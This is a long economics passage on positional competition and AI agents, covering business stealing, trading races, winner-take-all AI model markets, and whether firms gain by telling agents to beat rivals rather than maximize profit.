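Bosworth and Snower (2021), in *Technological Advance, Social Fragmentation and Welfare*, come closest to turning preferences into a share of spending. They cite an estimate by Ronald Wendner and Lawrence Goulder that at least 20 percent of consumption is positional. In Bosworth and Snower's own model, productivity growth makes people worse off once the positional share exceeds 36 percent, because people put more time into status and less into relationships. That threshold deserves little weight. They report it as a non-positional share of 0.64, but their formula gives about 1.95 with the British values they list, and a share can't exceed 1. The 20 percent figure doesn't depend on this calculation, but it covers only consumer purchases, so it leaves out arms, lawsuits and most rivalry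 between firms.

### Separating stolen business from shared knowledge

When a company invests in research, it may develop a better product and take customers from its rivals, but other firms may also learn from its discoveries. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated these two effects in a 2013 study of US firms. They used patents to measure how similar firms' technologies were, and they also measured how much the firms' markets overlapped. If a firm's research helps firms with similar technology, that suggests a knowledge spillover, and if it hurts firms selling similar products, that suggests business stealing.

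Suppose a research project earns its owner 100, costs direct rivals 70 in lost profit, and is worth 90 to firms that build on the discovery. Seventy percent of the owner's gain is business stealing, yet the project adds 120 in total, more than the owner earns. Bloom and his co-authors concluded that such spillovers outweighed business stealing among the firms they studied.

The method can go wrong when two firms use similar technology and sell to the same customers, as two makers of the same chip do, because a gain in knowledge may then hide a loss of business. The method also relies on patents, so it suits research better than advertising, litigation or bidding for contracts.

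### Measuring one contest directly

Researchers can observe a single contest closely in high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Suppose a trading firm has offered to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00 when news raises their value to £10.05. Other firms race to buy at the old price while the seller races to cancel the offer. If the seller cancels first, no buyer profits. Otherwise, the fastest buyer makes £50 and the others get nothing.

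Ordinary trading records show only completed trades, so they don't reveal when traders raced to make them. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill used messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, which include orders that arrived too late and cancellations that failed. Researchers can use these messages to identify each race, see who lost, and add up the winnings. This method requires the least guesswork of any about what counts as positional, and it gives a basis for judging trading rules that slow the race.

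The result measures prize money, which differs from spending on the contest. Trading firms pay for engineers, fast connections and computers before they win anything. As in a Tullock contest, that spending could be a fraction of the prize money or all of it, depending on how many firms compete and how decisive a lead in speed is. The result also can't be used as an estimate for the rest of finance. Glode and Ordoñez (2024), in *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking*, point out that high-frequency traders also provide liquidity by standing ready to trade when others want to, which can benefit everyone in the market.

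### Estimating the positional share of one deployment

A deployer doesn't need a figure for the whole economy. It needs to know how much of its own agent's gain comes from rivals:

positional share = gain taken from rivals ÷ total gain.

Suppose a company sells 200 units a month and its rivals sell 800. After it deploys a sales agent, its own sales rise to 300 and theirs fall to 730. The market has grown from 1,000 to 1,030, so 30 of the company's extra 100 sales are new and 70 came from rivals, which makes the positional share 70 percent. If every rival copies the agent and it works equally well for them, each company takes 70 sales from the others and loses 70 to them, so its net gain is only 30.

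The company's accounts show the same extra 100 whether the positional share is 7 percent or 70 percent. To find the share, the company has to estimate what rivals would have sold without the agent. It could use the agent in some regions and not in others, then compare total market sales in both. Even this comparison can mislead if the company defines the market too narrowly. A customer who gives up a cinema subscription for a video game looks like new demand to a games company, but the cinema has lost a sale. Purchases that customers would otherwise have made next month also look like new demand at first.

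The positional share also matters when we account for what an agent costs. Suppose two firms can each buy an agent that adds 100 for its owner and takes 70 from the other firm, and assume that these effects add up. If the agent costs 40, the first firm to adopt it is 60 better off. Once both have it, each gains 30, pays 40 and is 10 worse off than before either adopted it. Neither will drop it, because a firm that did so alone would be 70 worse off instead of 10. Whenever the agent costs between 30 and 100, each firm has a reason to buy it, though both would be better off if neither did.

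A deployer could also limit its agent to finding new customers, while its rival's agent targets everyone. The table gives the change in sales before subtracting the cost of the agent.

| Positional share | Each firm gains if neither agent has a limit | A firm gains if only its own agent has the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 80 |
| 40% | 60 | 20 |
| 70% | 30 | −40 |
| 90% | 10 | −80 |

At 10 percent, the firm loses a ninth of its gain to the limit, which it might accept for a safer agent. At 70 percent, the firm sells less than it did before either side had an agent. The limit hurts the firm only because its rival doesn't have one. If both firms adopted it, they would do exactly as well as with two unlimited agents, since the sales that unlimited agents take from each other cancel out.

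### Whether better technology raises the share

The positional share can change as technology improves. In the model that Glode and Ordoñez analyse, two firms each divide their resources between creating value and taking some of the value that the other has created. A firm's profit is

(own value created × share it keeps) + (rival's value created × share it takes).

Now suppose a new technology doubles what each firm can create. Creating becomes twice as rewarding, but so does taking, because the rival has twice as much to take. The firms therefore divide their resources as before. If the technology instead makes both firms better at taking, each firm shifts resources towards taking, because the firm captures more from its rival and keeps less of what it creates. So a technology that improves both activities moves resources towards taking, even if it improves creating much more.

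Glode and Ordoñez illustrate this with firms that have 25 units of resources each. A firm that puts *s* units into creation produces φ*s*/(1 + *s*), and *x* units of taking capture a share φ*x*/(1 + *x*) of the rival's output, where φ is the level of technology. Solving their equations gives these results:

| Technology φ | Resources spent on taking | Output per firm | Output if nobody could take |
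|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 22% | 0.095 | 0.096 |
| 0.25 | 34% | 0.236 | 0.240 |
| 0.50 | 48% | 0.464 | 0.481 |
| 0.75 | 61% | 0.680 | 0.721 |
| 1.00 | 83% | 0.808 | 0.962 |

Output grows over most of the range because better technology makes up for the smaller effort. It peaks at about 0.82 shortly before φ reaches 1, then declines slightly. The percentages depend on the formulas Glode and Ordoñez chose for the example and are not estimates for any real industry, but the direction of the shift holds more generally.

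A firm that alone becomes better at creating value is an exception, because it puts more resources into creation. The first company to adopt a productive tool may therefore behave quite differently from companies in an industry where everyone has it. The shift can also reverse if a technology improves creation, leaves taking as difficult as before, and doesn't change how much each activity counts towards profits. A better crop variety might come close to meeting these conditions where property rights are secure.

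AI agents that can search, write and program seem unlikely to be an exception. Glode and Ordoñez note in the 2022 version of the paper that machine learning and AI have sped up the creation of new drugs and materials, but have also made it easier to reverse-engineer and copy a rival's innovations. Similarly, an agent that a company buys to write product manuals may be just as good at drafting legal threats. If the model is right, the positional share a company measures as an early adopter will be lower than the share it faces later.

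Supply may have the opposite effect. Vlad Tarko's *Polycentric status contests* (2026) models how producers respond when the price of a positional good rises. Tarko accepts that status contests become more prominent as societies grow richer, but predicts that markets will split the worst of them into several competing hierarchies, eliminate some, and turn others into more beneficial competitions for prestige. For instance, if membership of a city's only fashionable club gets too expensive, someone has a reason to open a second club based on a different idea of fashion. Tarko argues that governments often work against this process by propping up a single hierarchy.

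His argument is strongest where people can choose which ranking to care about. It is weaker for a company that needs a particular contract, or a state whose neighbour is building missiles, because neither can choose a different contest.

### What customers get out of the contest

A contest with a high positional share can still be useful. If the sales agent wins its 70 by offering a lower price, the customers who switch are better off, and if rivals cut their prices in response, so are customers who never switched. A 5 percent price cut across a market of 1,000 saves buyers about 50, which is more than the 30 in new sales. Rivalry can also lead firms to improve their products, and customers who leave a competitor because of an advertisement may have learned about a better product from it.

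Such benefits usually shrink as the contest intensifies. The first traders to react to news help bring prices up to date, but being a millionth of a second faster than another trader adds almost nothing for anyone else. Turner's test is to consider what more effort would achieve, given the effort on the other side. This suits the problem better than classifying whole professions, because a lawyer may be indispensable to a fair trial even though doubling both sides' legal budgets would leave most verdicts unchanged.

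The benefits to customers don't much alter the calculation when choosing between agents, because a firm that loses 70 in sales to a cheaper competitor loses them whether or not the public gains. But those benefits matter to a regulator considering a limit on everyone's agents, since a limit that also stopped price cuts could cost the public more than it saved.

### Whether the highest stakes are more positional

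Some high-stakes work, such as buying weapons or running an election campaign, is positional almost by definition. Defence was the largest item in Laband and McClintock's total, at 28 percent. But air traffic control, hospital care and dam maintenance also have high stakes, and a landing doesn't become less safe because another airport improves. An agent can do this kind of work to a fixed standard without falling behind a competitor.

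The clearest comparison between sectors comes from research by Benjamin Lockwood, Charles Nathanson and Glen Weyl, cited by Glode and Ordoñez. They measured the side effects of several professions on the rest of the economy and concluded that rent-seeking is particularly prominent in finance and law. Both professions handle large sums and can ruin a client, which gives some support to the idea that positional work is concentrated where the stakes are high. High pay in finance is also consistent with rent-seeking, which can bid up the pay of skilled people in Glode and Ordoñez's model, but it could also reflect rare and useful skills.

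This evidence is thin, and positional contests can have very low stakes. The winner of the trading race above, for example, earned £50. For wars and elections, the case rests mainly on the structure of the contest, and there is little measurement to support it. The economy-wide figures can't show how limited agents would fare there, because they mostly measure jobs and spending rather than what the loser of a contest stands to lose.

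## Measuring how much more the winner gets

A spending limit disadvantages an agent more when the winner gets much more than the runner-up. In the lottery contest, the winner received 100 and the loser nothing, so two maximizers spent 25 each. If the loser instead receives 60, only 40 is at stake and each maximizer spends 10, so a limit of 10 does not disadvantage an agent. A deployer therefore needs to know how steeply rewards rise towards first place.

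### Why a small lead can take a whole market

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen explained why a few performers earn far more than others who are nearly as good. First, most listeners would rather hear one excellent singer than several mediocre ones. Second, recordings and broadcasts let the best singer reach millions of people with hardly more work than it takes to reach a thousand.

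Software works similarly. Suppose a million people each want one program. Program A is worth $10 to each person, program B is worth $9.50, and copies cost nothing to make. Even if B's maker gives B away, A's maker can charge just under 50 cents and sell to everyone. A's maker earns almost $500,000 and B's maker earns nothing, although A is only about 5 percent better. If each copy took an hour of skilled work, A's maker could serve only a few thousand customers a year, and B's maker would serve many of the others.

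In this example, A's maker gets all the sales but only a twentieth of the value, because B's low price limits what A's maker can charge. The result also depends on all buyers agreeing that A is better. If some buyers preferred B, both programs would sell.

Robert Frank and Philip Cook extended the idea in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), arguing that such markets had spread from sport and entertainment to law, publishing and many other professions, and that the large prizes attract too many contestants. These markets can arise without cheap copying. In a billion-dollar lawsuit, a lawyer who raises the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth an extra $10 million to the client, even though that lawyer can handle only a few cases at a time.

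### Why those behind take gambles

Returns are convex when rewards rise faster than performance. Here is an invented example in which the best product on the market scores 100 for quality:

| Quality score | Reward |
|---|---|
| 60 | 2 |
| 70 | 5 |
| 80 | 15 |
| 90 | 40 |
| 100 or more | 100 |

A firm with a quality score of 90 is 90 percent as good as the leader but earns 40 percent as much. A firm at 80 earns 15 if it takes no risk. If it takes a gamble that is equally likely to raise its score to 90 or lower it to 70, its expected score stays at 80 but its expected reward rises to 22.5. The firm can gain even from a gamble that lowers its expected score. With a 25 percent chance of reaching 100 and a 75 percent chance of dropping to 60, its expected score falls to 70, but its expected reward is 26.5.

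The leader has the opposite incentive. If it takes an even gamble between 90 and 110, its expected reward falls from 100 to 70, because there is no extra reward above first place. So firms that are behind have the most reason to release an agent before they finish testing it. The lowest reward is also near zero, so a firm with little to lose doesn't bear most of the harm if the gamble goes wrong.

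A limited agent that sticks to ordinary actions, such as a quantilizer, will rarely pick a long shot that few people would try. That makes it safer, but a deployer who is far behind may want it to take the long shot.

### What to measure

Five measurements show how close a market is to winner-take-all:

| Measurement | How to take it | Sign that the winner takes most |
|---|---|---|
| Share by rank | Compare the revenue of first, second and fifth place | First place earns many times as much as second |
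| Switching costs | Estimate the time and money a customer needs to change supplier | They are high, so an early lead persists |
| Use of several suppliers | Find the share of each customer's spending that goes to its main supplier | It is close to 100 percent |
| Length of a lead | Time how long each leader stays in first place | Leads last for years |
| Catch-up time | Time how long followers need to match the leader's present level | It is longer than the leader needs to recover its investment |

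When switching costs are low, a slightly better product can take all the customers in a few weeks, but a rival can take them back just as quickly. High switching costs protect whoever was ahead when customers first chose.

### How AI companies share the market

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed public evidence on who buys which AI models. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of language models, and from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It measures use in tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies count when charging for their models.

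On OpenRouter in 2025, the largest developer's share ranged from about 25 to 50 percent, and the second-largest had 15 to 30 percent. The developers ranked sixth to tenth had a combined 5 to 15 percent. Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked first at some point that year.

Individual uses are more concentrated than the market as a whole because different developers lead in different uses. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Demirer and colleagues found scores between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, about what two or three equal firms would produce, and close to 8,000 for translation.

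These are shares of use, and revenue is probably more concentrated. Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, but they cost roughly 90 percent less than closed models of similar measured ability. If every open token sold for a tenth of the price of a closed one, that quarter of use would bring in about 3 percent of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly small, young software companies, and its data leave out direct use of ChatGPT. The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) notes that data on market shares are hard to obtain.

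Prices for a given level of ability have fallen sharply. The OECD's quality-adjusted index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, and Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly level in 2025, because they switched to better models as these came out.

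Among models on sale in December 2025, each additional point on an ability index was associated with a price about 3.9 percent higher. A 10-point lead therefore corresponds to a price 48 percent higher, and a 20-point lead to a price 118 percent higher. Prices rise faster than measured ability, as they would with convex returns. But ability alone explained only a tenth of the variation in prices, and better models may also cost more to run, so profits may not rise in the same way.

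Most customers don't buy the best model. In December 2025, the top model scored above 0.7 on this index (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), while 90 percent of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or lower.

### Whether customers switch

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, describes customers who stayed with a model that looked worse. In the spring of 2025, programmers could choose Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60.4 percent on a coding test without its extended reasoning mode. They could also choose Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent. Claude was still the most used model in both popular coding apps Fradkin examined. He suggests that the test may have missed something programmers value, or that they may have stayed because of the brand or because Claude worked better with their tools.

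Switching between models on OpenRouter is about as easy as it can be, because one connection gives access to all of them. A company that has built an agent into its accounts, passwords and security systems has more to redo if it switches. According to the OECD brief, deeper integration and bundled security products could raise switching costs as firms adopt agents.

New models also took fewer customers from rivals than one might expect. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while Demirer and colleagues saw little change in the use of other companies' models. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew quickly with no immediate drop in the use of other models.

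That suggests a low positional share, but the method can miss slower losses. It compares use in the 20 days before and after a release, in a market that was growing fast. If a rival's sales stayed level when they would otherwise have doubled, it lost business even though its sales never fell. After Grok Code Fast 1 came out, for example, xAI gained a good deal of market share from Google and Anthropic. An agent told to defend either company's market share would have treated this as a defeat, while one told to sell a fixed number of tokens would have seen no problem.

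The evidence on buying from several suppliers at once has shifted. Fradkin found that popular apps used a mixture of models, but an app combines the choices of many people, who may each have a single favourite. In the Azure data, which follow individual firms, the share using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter to nearly half between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of these firms still sent over 90 percent of their use to one model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation.

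However, the only widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so a firm that bought OpenAI's models there and Anthropic's elsewhere would appear in these data to buy only from OpenAI. The data show that firms tend to settle on one model for a given purpose, but they are weaker evidence of how many companies each firm buys from.

### How long a lead lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

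This count includes cases where a company overtakes its own model, so a developer may stay ahead for longer than seven weeks. But there is also turnover between companies. The OECD found that the number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and most stayed in that group for only a few months at a time.

Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. First place changes hands about twice in four months, with each leader holding it for a median of seven weeks. National leads have lasted longer. Every leading model from 2023 until at least the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

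Even with leads this short, a developer can't stop improving its best model. If it did, free alternatives of similar quality would appear within months and put pressure on its prices. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* similarly concludes that a fixed level of ability is unlikely to hold a market advantage for long, because models that run on a home computer are close behind the frontier. The contest has no natural ceiling, whether or not one company ends up with most of the revenue.

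### How sharply users respond to quality

*Competing bandits* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017) shows that when algorithms learn from their users, a firm does not necessarily have the strongest reason to adopt a better algorithm when customers always choose the best one.

In their model, two firms each recommend something to users, who arrive one at a time and choose a firm. A firm learns only from the users who choose it. To find better recommendations, it sometimes has to try an option that looks worse, which lowers quality today and may raise it later. Users know which algorithms the firms run, but not how previous users fared. Mansour and colleagues compare several ways in which users might choose:

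| How users choose | What happens to a better learning algorithm |
|---|---|
| Every user picks the firm with the higher expected quality | Neither firm experiments on purpose |
| Most do so, but some pick a firm at random | A sufficiently better algorithm eventually wins all the users who don't choose at random |
| The chance of choosing a firm rises smoothly with its quality | A better algorithm wins more easily, but both firms keep about half the users |
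| Everyone picks at random | Quality makes no difference to a firm's share |

In the first case, a firm that experiments looks slightly worse for a while, loses every user and learns nothing from the experiment. In the second case, the random users give it enough data to get through this period. The incentive to adopt a better algorithm is therefore weak when users ignore quality, strongest in the middle, and weak again when users leave over any small shortfall. Even in the middle, a better algorithm doesn't always win. A firm can beat any algorithm by alternating it with one that never experiments, so there is usually no stable outcome in which each firm settles on one algorithm.

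The AI market looks closer to the middle of this range than to either end. Several companies often host the same open-source model at different prices, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that raises its price by 1 percent loses only about 1.1 percent of its use. If buyers cared only about price, the cheapest host would get all the business. The estimate is a rough guide to what buyers want, because hosts differ in speed and reliability and OpenRouter's own software makes some of the choices. It also measures only their response to price, and they may respond more sharply to quality. Still, firms that try a second model for a small part of their work resemble the random users in the theory, because they give a trailing developer some business and feedback.

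### Two readings of the evidence

On the optimistic reading, leads are short, customers want different things, and new suppliers keep arriving. The OECD counted nine developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Anyone who only needs a model as good as the best one from a year ago can choose among several cheap ones.

The pessimistic reading starts with the cost of competing, as the five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investments in 2025. Markets are also concentrated. In 2023, three companies had 74 percent of the global cloud market, and Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for the graphics chips that AI models run on. The OECD brief, which cites Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra among others, lists several ways an early lead could grow. More users provide more data for improving a model, customers become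 locked in, and a company's models may help to build their successors. Developers that also own data centres and popular software can favour their own products.

Both readings can be right if the winner is a small group of companies. The company in first place changes every few weeks, but only a few companies can afford to compete for that position. On OpenRouter, the number of developers with closed models stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number with open models kept growing. The largest rewards could also go to a chipmaker that sells to all of these companies.

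The short leads are stronger evidence about the recent past because researchers have measured them directly. The arguments from data and AI-assisted research mostly concern what could happen later. If they are right, the median lead should lengthen and the four-month gap to open models should widen. Either change would be a reason to take winner-take-all outcomes more seriously.

### The best model and the best agent

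A model developer can sell its model to millions of customers at a low cost per copy, so Rosen's argument applies to it fairly directly. A firm that deploys an agent usually rents the model, and its rivals can rent the same one. If a new model improves all the firms' sales agents equally, the sales they take from one another cancel out, but the developer still collects its fees.

A deployer does better if it gets a model before its rivals do. Epoch AI reports that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software vulnerabilities before its public release. The OECD brief warns that this kind of selective access can favour large established firms in fields such as cybersecurity and finance. A deployer can also gain from private data or from fitting the agent better into its work, and rivals can't rent either of these.

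How much a better agent earns depends on its market. A small improvement can decide who wins a trading race, but may bring a translation agency hardly any new customers. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (2025) likewise finds that AI's effect on competition among the firms that use it depends heavily on their sector, size and access to data and other inputs.

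The prices customers pay for models give some indication of where a better agent is valuable. In late 2025, people using OpenRouter for search engine optimization, the work of moving a website up the search results, paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens. Translation users paid $0.17 and legal users $0.16. Search ranking is a purely positional contest, so its higher price is consistent with the idea that an edge is worth more against a rival. The legal price fits less well because lawyers also have opponents, though much of their work on the platform may be routine reading and drafting.

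AI agents that shop for people could make these markets more winner-take-all. Suppose 55 of 100 shoppers prefer brand A and 45 prefer brand B. If all 100 use agents that have learned the typical preference, A may get every sale. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews early evidence that buying agents concentrate demand on a few products, and that updating the underlying model can shift market shares substantially. A seller could then suddenly lose its lead even if neither its product nor its rival's had changed.

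## Deciding whether to tell an agent to beat its rivals

A company that expects first place to pay much better than second may be tempted to tell its agent to beat its rivals, not just to earn as much as it can. The two instructions often lead to the same decisions, since a better product raises both profit and rank. They lead to different decisions when an action costs the company money but costs a rival more. Suppose a customer is worth $300 in profit to whichever of two firms has it. Winning that customer from the rival adds $300 to the company's profit but $600 to its lead, because the rival also loses $300. An agent told to widen the lead would therefore offer the customer a $450 voucher to switch, even though the company would lose $150.

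Studies of managers mostly find that trying to beat rivals lowers profit. The main counterargument comes from game theory, where an aggressive objective can raise profit by making a rival back down.

### Managers who could see a rival's profit

J. Scott Armstrong and Fred Collopy published the best-known experiments on this in 1996. *Competitor-oriented Objectives* (Armstrong and Green, 2007) summarizes them and adds later evidence. Participants, acting as a firm's marketing manager, chose a high or low price for a new product. The high price would earn the firm $80 million over five years and the low price $40 million. One group saw only these figures, while two others also saw what the rival would earn.

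| Version | Rival's profit if the price is low | Rival's profit if the price is high | Participants who chose the low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information on the rival | Not shown | Not shown | 14% of 65 |
| Low price harms the rival | −$100 million | $40 million | 34% of 139 |
| Low price beats the rival | $20 million | $160 million | 60% of 60 |

In the last version, the low price halves the firm's own profit but puts it ahead of the rival. (Armstrong and Green's 2006 preprint has the two price headings the wrong way round, which makes the high price look like the bad choice. The published version corrects this.)

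Participants might have chosen the low price hoping to drive the rival out and profit later, so Armstrong and Collopy repeated the experiment with profits over 20 years. This time 45 percent chose the low price when it harmed the rival, and 30 percent when it beat the rival, compared with 12 percent of those who saw only their own profit. Armstrong and Green call the effect of the longer horizon modest, but the share in the "beat" version fell from 60 to 30 percent, so some participants in the first experiment may well have been thinking of later profits.

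In another variant, which removed the prospect of future gains, participants chose which of two brand managers to promote, one whose high price had earned a lot or one whose low price had earned little. Between 25 and 52 percent promoted the less profitable manager, depending on the version. This is harder to explain as long-term thinking, though there was no comparison group without information about the rival. Across all the variants, it is fairly clear that comparison with a rival influenced people's choices, but not how much.

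These experiments varied what people saw, but a deployer also chooses what to tell its agent. Keil and colleagues (2001) came closer to testing that second choice. They asked 54 employees of multinational companies to price a product against software presented as their classmates. Those told to maximize profit earned more than those told only to do their best. The second group mostly cut prices to gain market share, a relative objective that nobody had given them.

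Telling people to maximize profit doesn't always stop them from comparing themselves with rivals. Abramson, Currim and Sarin (2005) had executive MBA students each run one of five competing health-plan firms for eight rounds and told them to maximize total profit, which counted towards their grades. Students who could see their rivals' profits set lower prices than those who couldn't, and students who also saw market shares set lower prices still. If AI agents respond in the same way, deployers have to consider the data they give an agent as well as its goal. However, the experiment gave or withheld the information for the whole market at once, so it doesn't show that one firm would earn more by ignoring figures that its rivals use.

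Armstrong and Collopy's management game has the same limitation. In 1991, 51 students at the Wharton School ran 21 simulated firms in four separate but identical industries. Each firm started with a market value of $15 million, and the goal was to maximize that value by the end of the seventh simulated year. A questionnaire measured, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much the students wanted to beat or harm competitors.

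| Average rivalry in the industry | Average final value of a firm |
|---|---|
| 2.52 | $33.5 million |
| 2.67 | $33.8 million |
| 2.89 | $31.6 million |
| 3.14 | $21.7 million |

Three of the four industries ended nearly level, so the result depends mostly on the other one. The students also answered the questionnaire two weeks before the end, by which time being in a struggling industry might have made some of them more hostile. Armstrong and Green tested this explanation by polling 101 academics, most of whom said that pursuing market share was more likely when a firm was doing well. That is an opinion about managers in general, so it is weak evidence about these students.

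### Twenty large American firms

To study real companies, Armstrong and Collopy used interviews that the economist Robert Lanzillotti and colleagues had conducted with officials of 20 large US firms between 1948 and 1951 and again in 1956 and 1957. They devised a scale from 1, for firms that wanted only high profit, to 11, for firms that wanted only a larger market share. Two raters scored the firms and agreed closely. Armstrong and Collopy then compared the scores with each firm's after-tax return on investment over five nine-year periods.

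The more a firm focused its goals on its competitors, the lower its return tended to be. The correlation was −0.54 for 1938 to 1946, and between −0.37 and −0.45 in the four later periods. All four firms with only profit goals survived, while four of the six with only market-share goals failed.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. If four of these ten firms had failed at random, all four would have been in the market-share group about 7 percent of the time. The five correlations also come from the same 20 firms, so they are not separate tests. Armstrong and Green report a follow-up that extended the data to 1997 and found correlations from −0.28 to −0.73, but it covered the same firms.

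The groups were also in different businesses. The profit-only firms were DuPont, General Electric, Union Carbide and Alcoa. The market-share firms included a meat packer, a can maker, a grocery chain and a steel company, which may have earned less whatever their managers' goals were. But Alcoa had a lower return from 1947 to 1964 than the grocery chain A&P, which was at the market-share extreme of the scale. The correlation was strongest in the years before the first interview. Some of the objectives were already old by then, but a lasting feature of each industry could have produced much the same pattern by shaping both profits and goals.

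None of the 20 firms was a social network or an online marketplace, where each new user makes the product more valuable to the others. Such a market can end up with a single winner, so a firm may have good reason to give up early profit to gain users. Shrader (2001) studied 176 foreign market entries by 70 young US technology firms, which are somewhat closer to today's AI deployers. Those whose share prospectuses showed an ambition to lead their industry earned lower profits abroad over three years. This sample is larger and more recent, but the study still can't separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the kind of firm that adopts it.

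### What a larger market share is worth

Firms with a larger market share tend to earn more. Armstrong and Green cite a 1993 analysis of 48 studies that found an average elasticity of 0.20, so a market share 10 percent larger went with about 2 percent more profit. They argue that better products probably cause both, in which case a firm that gains market share by cutting prices won't earn the extra profit.

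Edeling and Himme (2018), in *When Does Market Share Matter?*, repeated the exercise with 863 estimates from 89 studies, and the average fell to 0.132. At that average, a firm that grows from 20 to 22 percent of its market could expect about 1.3 percent better financial results, even if the whole relationship were causal. According to the American Marketing Association's summary of the study in *JM Insights in the Classroom* (2019), customer relationships have about six times as strong an effect as market share, and brands about three times.

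Values vary widely around the average. Edeling and Himme found lower values for firms that sell to businesses than for those that sell to consumers, for services than for manufacturing, and for the United States than for Western Europe and emerging markets. A US company that sells accounting services to other firms therefore has a weak case for making market share its agent's goal, while a maker of consumer goods in an emerging market has a better one. Either company could instead give the agent a profit goal and let it pursue market share where that raises profit.

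### Making a rival back down

Aggression might not be the mistake it has seemed so far. In 1960, Thomas Schelling argued that someone can gain an advantage in bargaining by sending an agent whose incentives differ from their own. John Vickers applied this idea to competition between firms in 1985, as did Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* and Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* in 1987. In these models, owners who care only about profit still gain by giving their managers another goal, because rivals respond to it. This is known as strategic delegation.

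A small example shows how it works. Two firms make the same product. Each decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises, an arrangement that economists call Cournot competition. Firm A produces *a*, firm B produces *b*, and the price exceeds the cost of a unit by 1 − *a* − *b*. Firm A's profit is then

*a*(1 − *a* − *b*).

To maximize this, A should produce (1 − *b*)/2, and B should likewise produce (1 − *a*)/2. Both conditions hold when each firm produces 1/3, and each then earns 1/9.

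Now suppose that firm A tells its agent to maximize its profit lead over B, which is

(*a* − *b*)(1 − *a* − *b*).

A's profit minus B's is highest at *a* = 1/2, whatever B does. If B's agent maximizes profit and knows that A will produce 1/2, it cuts its own output to 1/4. The margin on each unit is then 1/4, so A earns 1/8 and B earns 1/16. Firm A earns more than it would have if it had told its agent to maximize profit.

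The gain disappears if firm B also gives its agent the lead objective. Both agents then produce 1/2, the price falls to cost, and neither firm earns anything. If only one firm switched its agent back to profit maximization, that firm would earn 1/16. Each firm therefore wants to be the only one whose agent has the lead objective. If firm A has to choose without knowing B's choice, and each agent then learns the other's objective, the lead objective raises A's expected profit only if the chance that B also chooses it is below about 18 percent.

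Fershtman and Judd study a milder version, in which owners reward managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue and choose the mixture. Suppose a unit costs 1 to make and the price is 2 minus total output, which gives the same margins as before. In equilibrium, each owner puts 80 percent of the weight on profit and 20 percent on sales revenue. Each firm produces 2/5 and earns 0.08, which is 28 percent less than if both managers had maximized profit. If only one owner switched back to rewarding profit alone, it would earn even less, about 0.071.

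| Firm A's agent maximizes | Firm B's agent maximizes | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Profit | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Lead over B | Profit, knowing A's goal | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Lead over B | Profit, unaware of A's goal | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| 80% profit, 20% sales | 80% profit, 20% sales | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Lead over B | Lead over A | 0 | 0 |

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a "preference selection game" in which people first choose their agents' goals and the agents then bargain with each other. This could become a race to the bottom, in which everyone picks ever more aggressive goals and destroys the gains they were bargaining over.

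### Why the rival has to know and believe it

If firm B doesn't know about A's objective, it keeps producing 1/3. Firm A's agent still produces 1/2, so the margin drops to 1/6 and A earns 1/12, a quarter less than with a plain profit goal. The lead objective benefited A only because B cut its output in response.

B also has to believe that the objective will stay in place. Once B has cut its output to 1/4, A's most profitable output is 3/8, which would earn it 0.141 instead of 0.125. So A would gain by announcing an aggressive agent and then secretly switching to one that maximizes profit. If B expects the switch, it has no reason to cut its output. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts, and argue that contracts change rarely enough for repeated competition to reveal them. A company can rewrite an AI agent's instructions in a minute, which makes an announcement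 about them less convincing unless an outsider can check which instructions the agent is running on.

There is little sign that firms use this strategy. Bloomfield notes in a University of Chicago dissertation that it works only if firms credibly disclose how they pay their managers, and that no earlier evidence showed firms doing this. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested whether pay for sales and profits followed the theory's predictions and failed to confirm them.

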